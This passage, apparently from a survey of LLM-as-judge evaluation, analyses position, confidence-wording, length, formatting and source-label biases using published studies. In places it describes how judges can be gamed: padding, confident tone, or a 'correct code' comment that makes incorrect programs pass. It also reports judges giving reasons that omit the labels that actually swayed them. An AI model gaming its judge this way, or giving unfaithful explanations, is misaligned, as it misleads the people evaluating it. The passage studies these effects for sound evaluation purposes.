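Qwen 3 8B's flip rates support this reading and don't depend on the disputed bias figure. Swapping the answers changed its verdict on 18.9% of the MT-Bench pairs and 36.7% of the JudgeBench pairs, far more than could result from the rare changes in its verdict when the same order was repeated.

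### Why the favoured slot varies

The 2023 results suggested that models typically prefer the first answer, but later tests have often found that they prefer the second. *LLM Judges Are Unreliable*, by James Padolsey of the Collective Intelligence Project, reports on eight models that were given repeated choices between two options. On average, they chose "Response B" about 61% of the time, though the models differed considerably.

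The same model can favour the first answer in one study and the second in another. *An Empirical Analysis on Large Language Models in Debate Evaluation* (2024) found that GPT-4 favoured the second candidate under every set of labels tested, whereas Zheng and colleagues had found that it favoured the first. In Yagubyan's study, GPT-4o-mini most often chose the first-shown answer on 21 of the 29 questions. When it compared news summaries in a study by Zarei and colleagues, it favoured the second in both prompt layouts.

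These results conflict only if the pull is a fixed property of the model. It seems instead to combine several influences, each of which depends on the prompt:

- **Labels.** In most prompts, the first-shown answer is also "A", so a preference for the letter looks like a preference for the slot. When Zheng and colleagues renamed the assistants, Claude-v1 went from favouring the first answer on 75.0% of pairs to favouring it on 11.2% and the second on 28.7%. GPT-4 barely changed. In Padolsey's tests, small changes of label or wording moved the preference by 5–10 percentage points or more, and neutral labels such as "ID_123" reduced it by 4–7 points without always removing it.
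- **Layout.** In the summary study, the favoured slot was usually the one next to the article. DeepSeek-V3.1 favoured the first summary when the article came before the summaries and the second when it came after them. The slot next to the article had the advantage in seven of the eight combinations of judge and layout, though in one of them by only a single percentage point.
- **Instructions.** Telling a judge to ignore the order can make things worse. With the labels "(A)" and "(B)", an instruction to avoid position bias increased the preference for the second option by more than 5 points in Padolsey's tests. *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators* (2023) had already shown verdicts flipping under a prompt with such an instruction.

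Models differ in their training data and methods, so they can respond differently to the same letter or layout. An evaluator therefore has to measure the bias with the exact prompt and judge model they will use. Whether the bias comes from the letter or the slot matters less for correcting it, because swapping the answers while the labels stay with the slots reverses both effects.

### Random order

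One remedy that needs no extra calls is to choose the order at random for each pair. Over many pairs, position bias then helps each system about as often as it hurts it. Zheng and colleagues considered this effective at a large scale.

Randomising the order of the answers does not correct position bias in a single verdict. At temperature 0, if the judge's preference between the two answers (|d|) is weaker than its position bias (|b|), the answer in the favoured slot wins, and chance decides which answer that is. This adds noise to a comparison of systems and is a poor way to choose an answer for a particular user.

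A benchmark can become meaningless if the order of the answers is not randomised. The standard program for loading RewardBench puts the preferred answer first in every pair, so a judge that always returned "A" would score 100%. Norman and colleagues randomised the order of each pair before testing their judges.

### Both orders, with disagreement counted as a tie

A more cautious method is to judge each pair in both orders and declare a winner only if the same answer wins twice. Zheng and colleagues used this rule in their main experiments. It doubles the number of calls and can leave many pairs without a winner. In the forced-choice summary comparisons, 24–53% of pairs had no winner.

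Discarding the verdicts that flip when the answers are swapped may reduce accuracy only slightly. In the JudgeBench tests by Shaik and colleagues, the verdict from the original order was correct on only 47–51% of the pairs that flipped, about as good as guessing. It was correct on 60–69% of the pairs that did not flip, so about a third of the remaining verdicts were still wrong.

The benefit also depends on how an evaluator scores ties. In Soumik's test on 400 MT-Bench pairs, the rule raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's agreement with human labels by 4.7 percentage points. A tie counted as correct when the human label was also a tie, so some of the gain may come from declaring more ties. The gain was not statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons in the study.

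Letting the judge declare a tie within each call does not replace this rule. When Zarei and colleagues added an "Equal" option to their simple prompt, disagreement between the two orders rose in six of eight settings. Judges often declared a tie in one order and picked a winner in the other. DeepSeek-V3.1 almost never used the option, but adding it changed the model's choices anyway, and its disagreement rate rose from 53% to 70% when the article came first.

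If a second call with the answers swapped is too expensive for every pair, an evaluator could reserve it for pairs whose verdicts seem likely to flip. Shaik and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict flips from the judge's internal activations just before its verdict. Given one pair that flipped and one that didn't, the classifier rated the first as more likely to flip 62–85% of the time, depending on the judge. They did not test how many calls this would save, and the method requires access to the model's internals, which commercial providers do not offer.

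### Averaged probabilities

The averaging that Wang and colleagues used, described earlier, also takes two calls, but unlike the tie rule it keeps the strength of each preference. *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators* (2023) uses a version that doesn't need token probabilities, because it has the judge score both answers in each order and averages each answer's scores across the two orders.

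Under the model with a constant pull, the averaged probability always favours the answer with the higher quality, but it understates how strongly the judge prefers that answer. In the last row of the table, with d = 1 and b = 3, the average is 0.55, while the probability without any pull would be 0.73. Cai and colleagues show that averaging the log-odds avoids this. In the same row, the log-odds are 4 and −2, and their average is 1, which equals d. The difference matters if an evaluator uses the probability as a measure of confidence or feeds it into a Bradley-Terry model.

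Averaging over the two orders helps less when the model writes an explanation before its verdict, because an answer whose verdict flips may then get a probability of 0.99 in one order and 0.01 in the other, which averages to 0.5, still a tie.

### Fitted order effects

DIAL estimates the effect of answer order from the whole set of comparisons. It gives each system a strength score, as a Bradley-Terry model does, and adds one term per judge for the order effect. This kind of fit can correct for the effect even when most pairs appear in only one order.

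Suppose a judge compares system X with Y, Y with Z, and Z with X, always with the first-named system shown first. If the log-odds of choosing the first answer equal the quality difference between the two systems plus a constant pull b toward the first slot, the quality differences around the loop add up to zero and the three log-odds add up to 3b. The evaluator can therefore calculate b even though no pair appeared in both orders. This is not possible if the evaluator compares every new system with the same baseline and always lists the baseline first, because any advantage of the first slot then looks like extra strength in the baseline.

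Cai and colleagues collected more than 410,000 verdicts from 21 judges, with the answers shown in both orders, and found order effects that differed in size and direction. For the five most order-sensitive judges, they then removed 95% of the comparisons in one of the two orders. Ranking methods that ignored order became much worse at predicting human preferences, while the fits that included an order term remained stable.

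This method needs enough comparisons to estimate the effects reliably, and it assumes that a judge's position bias is the same for every pair. In simulations by Cai and colleagues, the correlation between the estimated and true rankings (Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings) fell from 0.97 to 0.93 as the bias varied more between pairs. The fit also leaves out ties, which could depend on the order, and it corrects the systems' scores without identifying which verdicts were wrong.

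### Errors that survive a swap

All of these remedies are meant to recover the judge's estimate of the quality difference, which can be wrong. If the judge favours the flat answer of 90 days over the hedged answer of 92 with d = 1 and a pull of 0.4, it will choose 90 in both orders. Randomising the order won't change the verdict, the tie rule will keep it, and averaging the log-odds will return exactly the judge's mistaken preference.

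## How confident or hedged wording changes the verdict

A model's preference for confident wording remains when the two answers switch positions, because the wording moves with the answer. To measure this preference, researchers keep an answer's content fixed and change only how confident it sounds.

A judge's preference for confident wording may affect the verdict only when the two answers are equally correct. It does more damage if it makes the judge choose a confident wrong answer over a hedged correct one.

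### What a hedge can mean

Hedged wording can reflect real doubt. *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) describes a question-answering system that expresses its confidence in words. When the system ran on a Qwen model, claims with words like "certainly" were right 79.9% of the time, claims with "likely" 41.7%, and claims with "possibly" 28.3%.

Unprompted hedges are a weaker clue to whether an answer is correct. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time and unhedged answers 40.2%, but three quarters of the wrong answers had no hedge. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) also found that a model's internal confidence when using a given phrase varied substantially between datasets.

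Some hedges add nothing to an answer. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026), a method for training models to caption images, penalizes captions that hedge most of their claims, because a model could use such hedging to game the judge that supplies its reward. A typical caption of 150–300 words can contain one to three hedges without penalty.

A judge that cannot check the facts has some reason to prefer the unhedged answer. Suppose one answer in a pair is right, the other is wrong, and only one is hedged. If the two answers are independent, the error rates from *Wrong with Confidence* imply that the unhedged answer would be right about 73% of the time. The real advantage is probably smaller, because models may hedge more on hard questions, where unhedged answers are also wrong more often.

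*One Bias After Another* (2026) sets out how an unbiased scorer should rank four versions of an answer: correct and direct first, then correct and hedged, then wrong and hedged, and wrong and direct last. If the correct answer is 92 days, for example, a judge should not prefer "There are 90 days" to "I think there are 90". The study tested reward models, which are models trained to score answers, and all of them significantly preferred direct wrong answers to hedged wrong ones. Their accuracy also fell by an average of 22.6% when the correct answer expressed uncertainty.

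Well-placed hedges help readers reject wrong statements. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) reports an experiment in which people accepted 59% of an AI partner's wrong statements when none were hedged and 34% when researchers hedged exactly those statements. Acceptance of correct statements barely changed. When the AI's own uncertainty determined the hedges, 13 of the 42 hedges were on correct statements, and the benefit was no longer statistically significant.

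### EMBER: the same answers with different markers

*Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024), by Lee, Hwang and colleagues, introduced a benchmark called EMBER. The researchers collected the 20 phrases language models use most to express certainty, such as "I am confident" and "undoubtedly", and the 20 they use most to express doubt, such as "I'm not sure". GPT-4o added these phrases to existing answers without changing their content, and the researchers checked the results by hand. Each answer has a neutral, a confident and a hedged version.

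In the question-answering part, the judge sees one of 2,000 answers alongside a reference answer and decides whether the first is correct. Hedging GPT-4's correct answers reduced the share that GPT-4o accepted from 92.7% to 73.7%, and the share that Llama-3-8B, a small open-weight model, accepted from 95.0% to 47.8%. Llama-3-70B's acceptance rate fell by only 3.0 points. Hedging also raised the share of wrong answers that GPT-4o rejected from 82.1% to 88.6%, so it made GPT-4o more likely to choose "incorrect" whether or not the answer was right.

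The paper's description of GPT-4-turbo as an exception that often favoured answers with markers seems to be a mistake. In the separate results for each dataset, this judge's acceptance rate for GPT-4's correct answers fell by about 3 points when hedging was added. The combined table appears to swap the columns for correct and incorrect answers.

The wording hardly affected human raters who also had the reference answer. On a sample of 100 answers, they judged 87.3% correctly in the neutral and strengthened versions and 87.0% in the hedged version. But some of the inserted hedges do more than soften a claim. About 10% of them were "I cannot provide a definitive answer", and a strict judge might not count whatever follows that phrase as an answer.

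The instruction-following part is closer to the single bare call. It has 823 instructions, each with a correct answer and a plausible wrong one, both written by GPT-4o. The prompt asks which output is correct, forbids explanations and supplies no reference. Lee and colleagues ran every pair in both orders and averaged the results, which gave these percentages of correct choices:

| Correct answer | Wrong answer | Llama-3-8B | GPT-3.5-turbo | Llama-3-70B | GPT-4-turbo | GPT-4o |
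|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | Neutral | 77.0 | 77.3 | 88.5 | 92.9 | 93.3 |
| Neutral | Hedged | 94.1 | 90.4 | 95.5 | 94.9 | 96.2 |
| Neutral | Strengthened | 84.1 | 81.7 | 90.4 | 93.9 | 95.1 |
| Strengthened | Neutral | 67.4 | 70.4 | 83.3 | 89.8 | 90.9 |
| Hedged | Strengthened | 52.2 | 63.4 | 75.8 | 88.8 | 90.3 |
| Hedged | Neutral | 46.8 | 58.0 | 72.0 | 86.3 | 88.3 |

Hedging only the correct answer reduced every judge's accuracy, by 5 points for GPT-4o and 30 for Llama-3-8B. Asking Llama-3-70B to reason first reduced its drop in accuracy from 16.5 points to 7.7, while a one-line warning that such wording might be misleading reduced it only to 14.2. In the question-answering part, however, reasoning increased the same judge's drop on GPT-4's correct answers from 3.0 points to 13.6.

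### More confidence does not always win

Confident phrases also counted against an answer in EMBER. All five judges became less accurate when such phrases were added to the correct answer and more accurate when they were added to the wrong one. A judge with this tendency would favour "There are 92 days" over "There are undoubtedly 92 days".

Judges favored assertive wording in *Faithful or Fabricated?* Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) gave five small open-weight judges two summaries of the same document and rewrote one in a more assertive tone, keeping its facts. This moved 4–11% of verdicts toward the assertive summary when the judge gave a direct verdict with a brief explanation, and 8–14% when the prompt also listed four criteria, such as accuracy and fluency. The paper gives no confidence intervals, so the difference between the prompts may be partly noise.

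The two studies may have reached different results because they made answers sound confident in different ways. Adding a phrase like "with a high degree of certainty" can make a one-line answer sound odd, while rewriting the whole answer can make it sound assertive and still read naturally. Neither study tested this explanation.

Judges of image descriptions may even favour hedges. *Reducing Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs with Modality-Aware Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) examined a dataset of responses rated by GPT-4V. In pairs of similar length, the preferred responses contained 1.48 times as many hedges, such as "appears to" and "could be", as the rejected ones. Some of the preferred responses may simply have been more accurate, but the study also found that judges can reward longer, more hedged responses when the visual content stays fixed.

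### PolyJudge-Uncertain: tone as a tie-breaker

Datta and Baitalik (2026), in *Confidence as a Tie-Breaker*, tested separately how tone affects the choice between equally correct answers and whether it can override correctness. Their benchmark, PolyJudge-Uncertain, starts from 320 short factual questions, each with a reference answer and a wrong alternative. Each question appears in English, Hindi, Bengali and Hinglish (a mix of Hindi and English). In each language, both the correct and the wrong answer have an assertive and a hedged version, making 5,120 items.

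Fixed sentence templates kept the content the same across versions, and the hedged versions began with phrases such as "I think" or "probably". GPT-4o-mini was the only judge, and every call included the reference answer. In pointwise calls, it judged whether one answer was correct. In pairwise calls, it compared two answers in random order and chose the more correct one or declared a tie.

In a pilot with 80 items from five questions, GPT-4o-mini accepted 95% of the correct assertive answers but only 60% of the correct hedged ones, which seemed to show a large pointwise penalty for hedging. Datta and Baitalik inspected the errors and found that some of the Hindi templates were unnatural or ambiguous, so the judge could have misread them. They simplified the templates and added automatic quality checks.

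The penalty disappeared in the final benchmark, where GPT-4o-mini accepted 99.84% of the correct assertive answers and 99.92% of the correct hedged ones. It made ten pointwise errors in 5,120 calls, seven of them because the benchmark counted "Luna" as a wrong name for the Moon. This does not show that the penalty in EMBER was also an artefact, because EMBER was in English, its researchers had checked the wording by hand, and many of its hedges expressed more doubt than "I think".

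The pairwise preference remained:

| Pair | Assertive answer won | Hedged answer won | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both correct | 1,276 | 0 | 4 |
| Both incorrect | 116 | 30 | 1,134 |
| Hedged correct, assertive incorrect | 2 | 1,277 | 1 |

Confident wording helped an answer win when both answers were equally correct, but it almost never made a wrong answer beat a correct one. A judge that followed this pattern would nearly always choose "There are 92 days" over "I think there are 92", but would also choose "I think there are 92" over "There are 90 days".

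Choosing the direct version of a correct answer is consistent with the ranking in *One Bias After Another*, but the task was to choose the more correct answer, so two equally correct answers should tie. GPT-4o-mini could declare ties, and did so for 89% of the pairs with two wrong answers. Datta and Baitalik suggest that a short assertive answer may look more like the expected reference answer. That would explain why the model treated correct and wrong pairs differently, since neither of two wrong answers matches the reference.

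In the log-odds model from the previous section, ignoring position, the log-odds of choosing the assertive answer are d + t, where d is the judge's estimate of how much better that answer is and t is the judge's bias toward assertive wording. When both answers are correct, d is close to 0, so even a tiny positive t can decide the verdict at temperature 0. When the assertive answer is wrong, d is negative, and the judge favors that answer only if t is larger than |d|. For example, if d = −4 and t = 1, the log-odds are −3, and the judge chooses the hedged correct answer with a probability of 0.95.

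We can therefore infer from the 1,276 wins that t was nearly always positive, but we can infer little about its size. *Bias in the Loop* (2026) tested a related cue on computer code by placing the sentence "Communicates in a confident, constructive tone" before one of two solutions. In one example, this raised the probability of the correct solution from 0.012 to 0.707, a change of 5.3 in log-odds, even though the sentence only praised the solution's tone and left the solution itself unchanged. In other examples, the verdict stayed the same.

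### When the judge has no reference

When GPT-4o-mini was given a reference answer, it only had to check which of the two answers matched it. Without a reference, d depends on whether the judge can recall or work out the correct answer. If it can't, d may be close to 0 even though one answer is wrong, and the tie-breaker can then select the wrong one.

EMBER's pairwise results fit this account. Without a reference, GPT-4o chose a hedged correct answer over a confidently worded wrong one 90.3% of the time, and Llama-3-8B did so 52.2% of the time. With a reference, GPT-4o-mini chose the hedged correct answer in 99.8% of the comparable PolyJudge-Uncertain pairs. The studies used different judges, tasks and markers of confidence or doubt, so the missing reference may explain only part of the gap. Running the same pairs with and without the reference would test this directly.

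Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested newer judges without a reference answer in *The Judge Can Debias Itself*. They took 500 samples from TruthfulQA, a public set of questions that often invite false answers, and had a language model make the wrong answers assertive and the correct ones hedged. The prompt told the judge to focus on factual correctness and give no explanation, although the models kept their default reasoning abilities. Claude Opus 4.6 chose the correct answer 99.0% of the time, Gemma 4 26B 92.8% and gpt-oss-120b 92.4%.

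Confident wording therefore rarely misled the strongest of these judges on this kind of question. The other two judges' errors are harder to interpret. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes judgment bias, caused by an irrelevant feature, from judgment error, caused by missing knowledge or poor reasoning. It measures bias only on pairs that the judge got right before the wording was changed. Yin and colleagues report no results for neutrally worded versions, so some of the 7–8% of wrong choices could be judgment errors. Their manipulation was also uneven, since one of their printed examples of a hedged answer contains no hedge.

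A warning about confident wording raised gpt-oss-120b's accuracy to 96.0% and Gemma's to 96.4%, while Claude's stayed at 99.0%. But the hedged answer was correct in every pair by design, so a judge that always chose it would score 100%. The test therefore cannot show whether the warning would make a judge favor hedged answers even when they are wrong.

Tone can also mislead people who have no reference answer. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, asked models to answer in either an assertive or an uncertain style and compared crowdworkers' error reports with their own more careful checks. The crowdworkers missed factual errors in general, and more of them in assertive answers. Ratings of assertiveness and overall quality had a correlation of 0.68, though better answers may simply have sounded more assertive. EMBER's raters could compare each answer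 with a reference, so they had less need to rely on tone.

### Why side-by-side comparison can enlarge the preference

In PolyJudge-Uncertain, the preference for assertive wording appeared only in pairwise judging. *The Comparative Trap* (Jeong, Park and colleagues, 2025) argues that comparing answers side by side makes judges rely more on superficial differences. It tested the same judges on answers shown side by side and one at a time, using LLMBar-Adversarial, 319 pairs in which the worse answer looks good but does not follow the instruction.

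GPT-3.5-turbo chose the better answer in 52.4% of these pairs when it scored the answers separately, but in only 36.1% when it compared them directly. Separate scoring was also more accurate for Llama-3.1-8B (by 12.8 points), GPT-4o-mini (10.0), GPT-4 (5.0) and GPT-4o (1.9). On ordinary answers from MT-Bench, the four OpenAI judges were 5 to 17 points more accurate with direct comparison. Direct comparison therefore reduces accuracy mainly when the worse answer is the more attractive one.

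Jeong and colleagues then read the explanations for 100 wrong pairwise verdicts. In 64 of them, the judge correctly described the flaw in the worse answer but still chose that answer. They compare this to how people simplify a difficult choice by focusing on a few conspicuous features.

In one test, the judge assessed each answer in a separate call before comparing the two. GPT-3.5-turbo's accuracy rose from 36.1% to 54.2%. When it wrote the same kind of assessments with both answers in view, accuracy reached only 37.6%, so the gain came mostly from separating the answers. For GPT-4o, separate assessments added 0.3 percentage points.

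These traps were not designed to test tone, so they only indirectly support the explanation for confident wording. Also, pairwise calls in PolyJudge-Uncertain could reveal a slight preference between two correct answers, which pointwise calls would hide because they could return only "correct" or "incorrect".

### What a tie-breaker does to a win rate

Suppose two systems each answer 80% of questions correctly, and their errors are independent. One always sounds assertive and the other always hedges. Both are right on 64% of questions, only the assertive one is right on 16%, only the hedging one is right on 16%, and neither is right on 4%.

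The table applies the rates from PolyJudge-Uncertain to 1,000 questions. Datta and Baitalik did not test an assertive correct answer against a hedged wrong one, so the second row assumes that the judge always picks the correct answer.

| Which system is right | Questions | Assertive wins | Hedged wins | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 640 | 638 | 0 | 2 |
| Only the assertive system | 160 | 160 | 0 | 0 |
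| Only the hedged system | 160 | 0 | 160 | 0 |
| Neither | 40 | 4 | 1 | 35 |
| Total | 1,000 | 802 | 161 | 37 |

If each tie counts as half a win, the assertive system has a win rate of about 82%, although both systems are equally accurate. This figure assumes that rates from short factual questions, with one small judge and a reference answer, apply to the new comparison. It also assumes that the two systems make errors independently, but real systems tend to fail on the same hard questions. If the two systems were right on exactly the same questions, the assertive one's win rate would be about 91%.

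At the same rates, the less accurate system can rank first. If the hedged system were right every time and the assertive one still 80% of the time, the assertive system would win about 80% of the comparisons, because the hedged system would win only when the assertive one was wrong.

Lee and colleagues found that hedged wording could reverse the verdict when Llama-3-70B was the judge. With neutral wording, GPT-4o's answers won 58.6% of comparisons against GPT-3.5-turbo's. They won only 22.8% after the researchers added hedges to them.

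## How length, source labels and the judge's own style change the verdict

Swapping the order of the two answers does not remove a judge's preference for longer answers or confident wording. Length is harder to study than tone because extra words often carry extra information, so a judge may be right to reward them.

### Padded answers and length-controlled win rates

To separate length from content, Zheng and colleagues took 23 MT-Bench answers that contained a numbered list and had GPT-4 rephrase each list without adding information. They put the rephrased list before the original, so five items became ten and every point appeared twice. Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 each preferred the padded version in 21 of 23 cases (91.3%), and GPT-4 did so in 2 (8.7%). Repetition makes an answer worse, so preferring the padded version was a clear error, though this 2023 test was small.

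*Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) summarises studies in which GPT-4, as the judge, tended to favour longer answers even when quality was comparable. This bias matters most on a leaderboard. AlpacaEval, for example, has a judge compare each system's answers with those of a fixed baseline, so developers could raise a system's win rate by making it write more.

In 2024, Dubois and colleagues introduced length-controlled AlpacaEval, which keeps the judge's verdicts and corrects the win rate afterwards. They fitted a logistic regression that predicts the verdicts from the system's identity, the difference in length between the two answers and the difficulty of the question. They then used it to calculate what the win rate would have been if the answers had been the same length.

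Suppose a system's log-odds of beating the baseline are 0.8 on a typical question, and the regression attributes 0.6 of that to longer answers. The raw win rate is about 69%, but without the length term the log-odds are 0.2 and the win rate is about 55%. The regression can separate the effect of length from the rest because the length difference varies from question to question. If the system wins mainly where its answer is much longer than the baseline's, the length term is large.

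The same pattern would appear if longer answers won because they were more informative. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* describes an analysis that attributed most of the advantage of long answers to this. The correction may therefore remove credit that a thorough system deserved. AdapAlpaca, a variant that came out of that analysis, compares answers of similar length instead.

### The near-zero correlation in the 21-judge study

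Norman and colleagues measured length bias on MT-Bench as the correlation between the verdict and the difference in length between the two answers, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one. The correlation was below 0.011 for all 21 judges and below 0.005 for all but three. They conclude that sensitivity to length has fallen substantially over the past two generations of models.

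With 2,391 pairs, chance typically produces correlations of about 0.02 in either direction. The results are therefore indistinguishable from zero, as are the differences between judges.

A judge can be biased even if its verdicts have zero correlation with length. If the longer answers in a benchmark are usually better, a good judge should have a positive correlation, and zero would suggest that it undervalues them. If the shorter answers are usually better, zero could hide a preference for length. The natural comparison is with the correlation between length and the human labels on the same pairs, but Norman and colleagues give only the judges' figures.

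If a judge agrees with the human label on 83% of pairs, which is typical of this study when ties are left out, and its disagreements are unrelated to length, its verdicts' correlation with length should be 0.83 − 0.17 = 0.66 times that of the human labels. A judge's correlation of 0.01 would then imply about 0.015 for the human labels. Either the human votes hardly depend on length, or the judges' disagreements favor shorter answers enough to cancel a human preference for longer ones, or something in the calculation hides the relationship. The MT-Bench votes are public, so other researchers could check.

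Norman and colleagues also caution against generalising the result, because they used only one pairwise prompt and one definition of length bias. A prompt that asks for detail, for example, might make length matter more.

### Judges that still prefer longer answers

Soumik tested five of the same judges on 50 pairs in which one answer was an expanded version of the other. The expanded answers were about 2.8 times as long but added no facts, so Soumik treats a tie as the right verdict. The last column gives the share of pairs the longer answer won minus the share the shorter one won.

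| Judge | Correlation with length in the 21-judge study | Net preference for the expanded answer |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.0011 | +0.44 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.0025 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.0009 | +0.24 |
| GPT-4o | 0.0031 | −0.04 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.0035 | −0.12 |

Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 2.5 Pro clearly favoured the longer answers, although their verdicts on MT-Bench had almost no correlation with length. Soumik describes Claude Sonnet 4 as preferring concise answers, but it chose the concise answer only six more times than the longer one across 50 pairs, which could be chance.

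The two results are compatible if length works as a tie-breaker, as assertive wording did for GPT-4o-mini. Most MT-Bench pairs differ in quality, while the two answers in each of Soumik's pairs had nearly the same content. The preference for the expanded answers may not have been a mistake, since Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the expansions and some readers might find an elaborated explanation easier to follow. In 25 other pairs, Soumik cut a complete answer to about 40% of its length, and every judge chose the complete version at least 88% of the time.

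Zarei and colleagues found a strong association with length in ordinary model output. They asked four models to summarise news articles in a tenth of their length, but many first drafts missed the target. When four judges compared these drafts, the longer draft won about 74% of the decided pairs, and the correlation between length and verdict averaged about 0.25. Two of the judges, GPT-4o-mini and gpt-oss-120b, were also in the 21-judge study, so the choice of judges alone cannot explain the gap between 0.25 and 0.01.

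Zarei and colleagues then had a program count the words in each summary and return it to the model that wrote it, with the count and the target, until the length was within 10% of the target. The longer summary now won about 57% of decided pairs. The correlation fell only to about 0.16, although winners averaged one word longer than losers. A difference that small is unlikely to sway a judge directly, so length was probably correlated with something else, such as how many of the article's facts a summary included or which model wrote it. The study had no human labels, so it cannot show how much of the original 74% was bias.

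*On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) found a length bias in three of four judge models but not in the fourth, Skywork, and suggested that differences in training may explain this.

### Formatting

Chat models often write in markdown, which uses symbols to mark headings, bullet points and bold text. Soumik gave the five judges pairs with the same content in markdown and in plain prose, and balanced the order. The net preference for markdown was +0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, +0.72 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, +0.68 for Claude Sonnet 4, +0.40 for Llama 3.3 70B and +0.10 for GPT-4o. This preference was larger than the position bias in the same study for every judge, and clearly larger than the length preference for all but Llama 3.3 70B.

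People might prefer markdown too, because it can make an answer easier to scan. Two annotators judged 30 of the pairs and chose the markdown version 57% of the time on average. On the same pairs, GPT-4o chose it 53% of the time and the other four judges 73–97%. Two people and 30 pairs give only a rough estimate of how often readers prefer markdown, but the highest judge rates are far above it.

Asking for step-by-step analysis before the verdict reduced the formatting preference from 0.76 to 0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 0.68 to 0.49 for Claude Sonnet 4. Soumik recommends converting both answers to the same format before judging, which removes the difference. This works when only the content is being judged, but not when good formatting is part of the task.

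### Labels for source and date

A prompt can also tell the judge where an answer came from. In *The Silent Judge*, Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025) tested the effect of such labels on 100 pairs of explanations from ELI5, a collection of Reddit answers to factual questions, and 100 pairs of short stories from LitBench, a creative writing benchmark. After each pair, they added one invented sentence about each text, such as "Response 1 was written by a human author." They then swapped the labels and ran the pair again. The texts and their order stayed the same, so only the labels gave the judge a reason to pick a different winner.

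For each pair of labels, the table shows how many percentage points more often the judge chose the first text when that text had the first label than when it had the second.

| Labels | GPT-4o, explanations | Gemini 2.5 Flash, explanations | GPT-4o, stories | Gemini 2.5 Flash, stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written in 2025 / in 1950 | 30 | 16 | 16 | 4 |
| Human / LLM | 4 | 6 | 16 | 22 |
| Human / unknown source | 7 | 3 | 14 | 6 |
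| LLM / unknown source | 4 | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| Human expert / unknown source | 18 | not reported | not reported | not reported |

GPT-4o, for instance, chose the first explanation 72% of the time when it had the 2025 label and 42% of the time when it had the 1950 label. Changes in opposite directions cancel out in these figures, so the labels may have changed more verdicts than the table shows. But a shift of 4 points is a net change of four verdicts and could be chance.

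Marioriyad and colleagues describe a hierarchy in which judges trust experts most, then other humans, then LLMs, then unknown sources. The larger shifts fit this order, although the study never compared an expert with an ordinary human. Some of Gemini's choices do not fit. When the first story was labelled "unknown", it won 79% of the time against a story labelled as human but only 53% against one labelled as LLM, even though LLMs rank below humans in the hierarchy. The labels may have changed how much the order of the stories affected the verdict, as well as how credible the sources seemed.

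In a larger study, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, tested six judges and added labels for the author's age, gender, ethnicity and education. The judges included GPT-4o again and several older or smaller models, such as Claude 3 Haiku and Gemma 3 27B. On the stories, the shifts had these ranges:

- "Human" over "LLM" moved verdicts by 7 points for Gemini 2.0 Flash and up to 45 for Gemma 3 27B.
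- "2025" over "1950" moved them by 9 points for Gemini 2.0 Flash and up to 71 for Claude 3 Haiku.
- "Educated" over "uneducated" moved them by 8 points for GPT-4o and up to 74 for Qwen3-235B.

Labels for gender and ethnicity had small effects with no consistent direction, at most 6 and 8 points.

Some of these labels could be reasonable evidence. A judge that cannot check an explanation of a scientific topic has reason to trust an expert and to suspect that an answer from 1950 is outdated. The labels are weaker evidence for stories, because the judge has the whole text and the author's education does not make the writing any better. Evaluators can avoid the problem by leaving names, sources and dates out of the prompt unless they want the judge to use them.

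### What the judge's explanation leaves out

Both studies asked for a short reason with each verdict. In the 2025 study, none of the reasons mentioned a label. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash attributed their choices to qualities such as clarity, fluency and completeness.

A net shift of 30 points means that at least 30 of the 100 pairs had a different winner after the labels changed places. For each of those pairs, the labels must have decided at least one of the two verdicts. If the explanations had honestly reported what decided each verdict, at least 30 of the 200 (15%) would have mentioned the date, but none did. For a shift of 4 points the minimum is only 2%, so the absence of any mention is only weak evidence that the explanations omitted the real reason.

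In the 2026 study, some judges did mention the labels, but how often they mentioned them was a poor indication of how much the labels affected their verdicts. On the factual explanations, Qwen3-235B referred to ethnicity in 46% of its reasons, although the ethnicity labels shifted its verdicts by only 3 points. On the stories, the education labels shifted its verdicts by 74 points, so at least 37% of its reasons should have mentioned them, but only 13% did.

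The reliable way to test for a bias is therefore to change the suspected feature, keep everything else fixed and see whether the verdict changes. Finding no trace of the bias in the judge's explanations does not rule it out.

The prompt format may account for part of the gap. The judge had to give its choice before its reason, so the reason cannot have influenced the verdict. A reason given first can influence the verdict, but may still be incomplete. Marioriyad and colleagues cite Turpin and colleagues (2023), who biased models towards particular answers and found that the models justified those answers in their step-by-step reasoning without mentioning what had biased them.

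A judge's explanation is still useful for checking claims about the answers. If the judge rejects an answer of 90 days because 31 + 30 + 31 is 92, anyone can verify the sum. But the judge's account of why it chose one answer over the other needs separate evidence.

### Labels and names inside computer code

Removing labels from the prompt does not help if the answer itself contains them. Programs often include comments, notes for human readers that the computer ignores. *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover* (Moon, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) added comments to correct and incorrect programs or renamed their variables, without changing what the programs did. Judges then reasoned step by step and decided whether each program was correct. This was pointwise judging, so the results apply only indirectly to pairs.

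Adding the comment "correct code" to Python programs raised the share of correct programs that GPT-4o accepted from 84.7% to 92.2%, but lowered the share of incorrect programs it caught from 63.1% to 51.0%. Average accuracy fell only from 73.9% to 71.6%, because the comment mainly made GPT-4o more willing to accept any program. In a pairwise comparison, a comment in only one program could unfairly favor that program.

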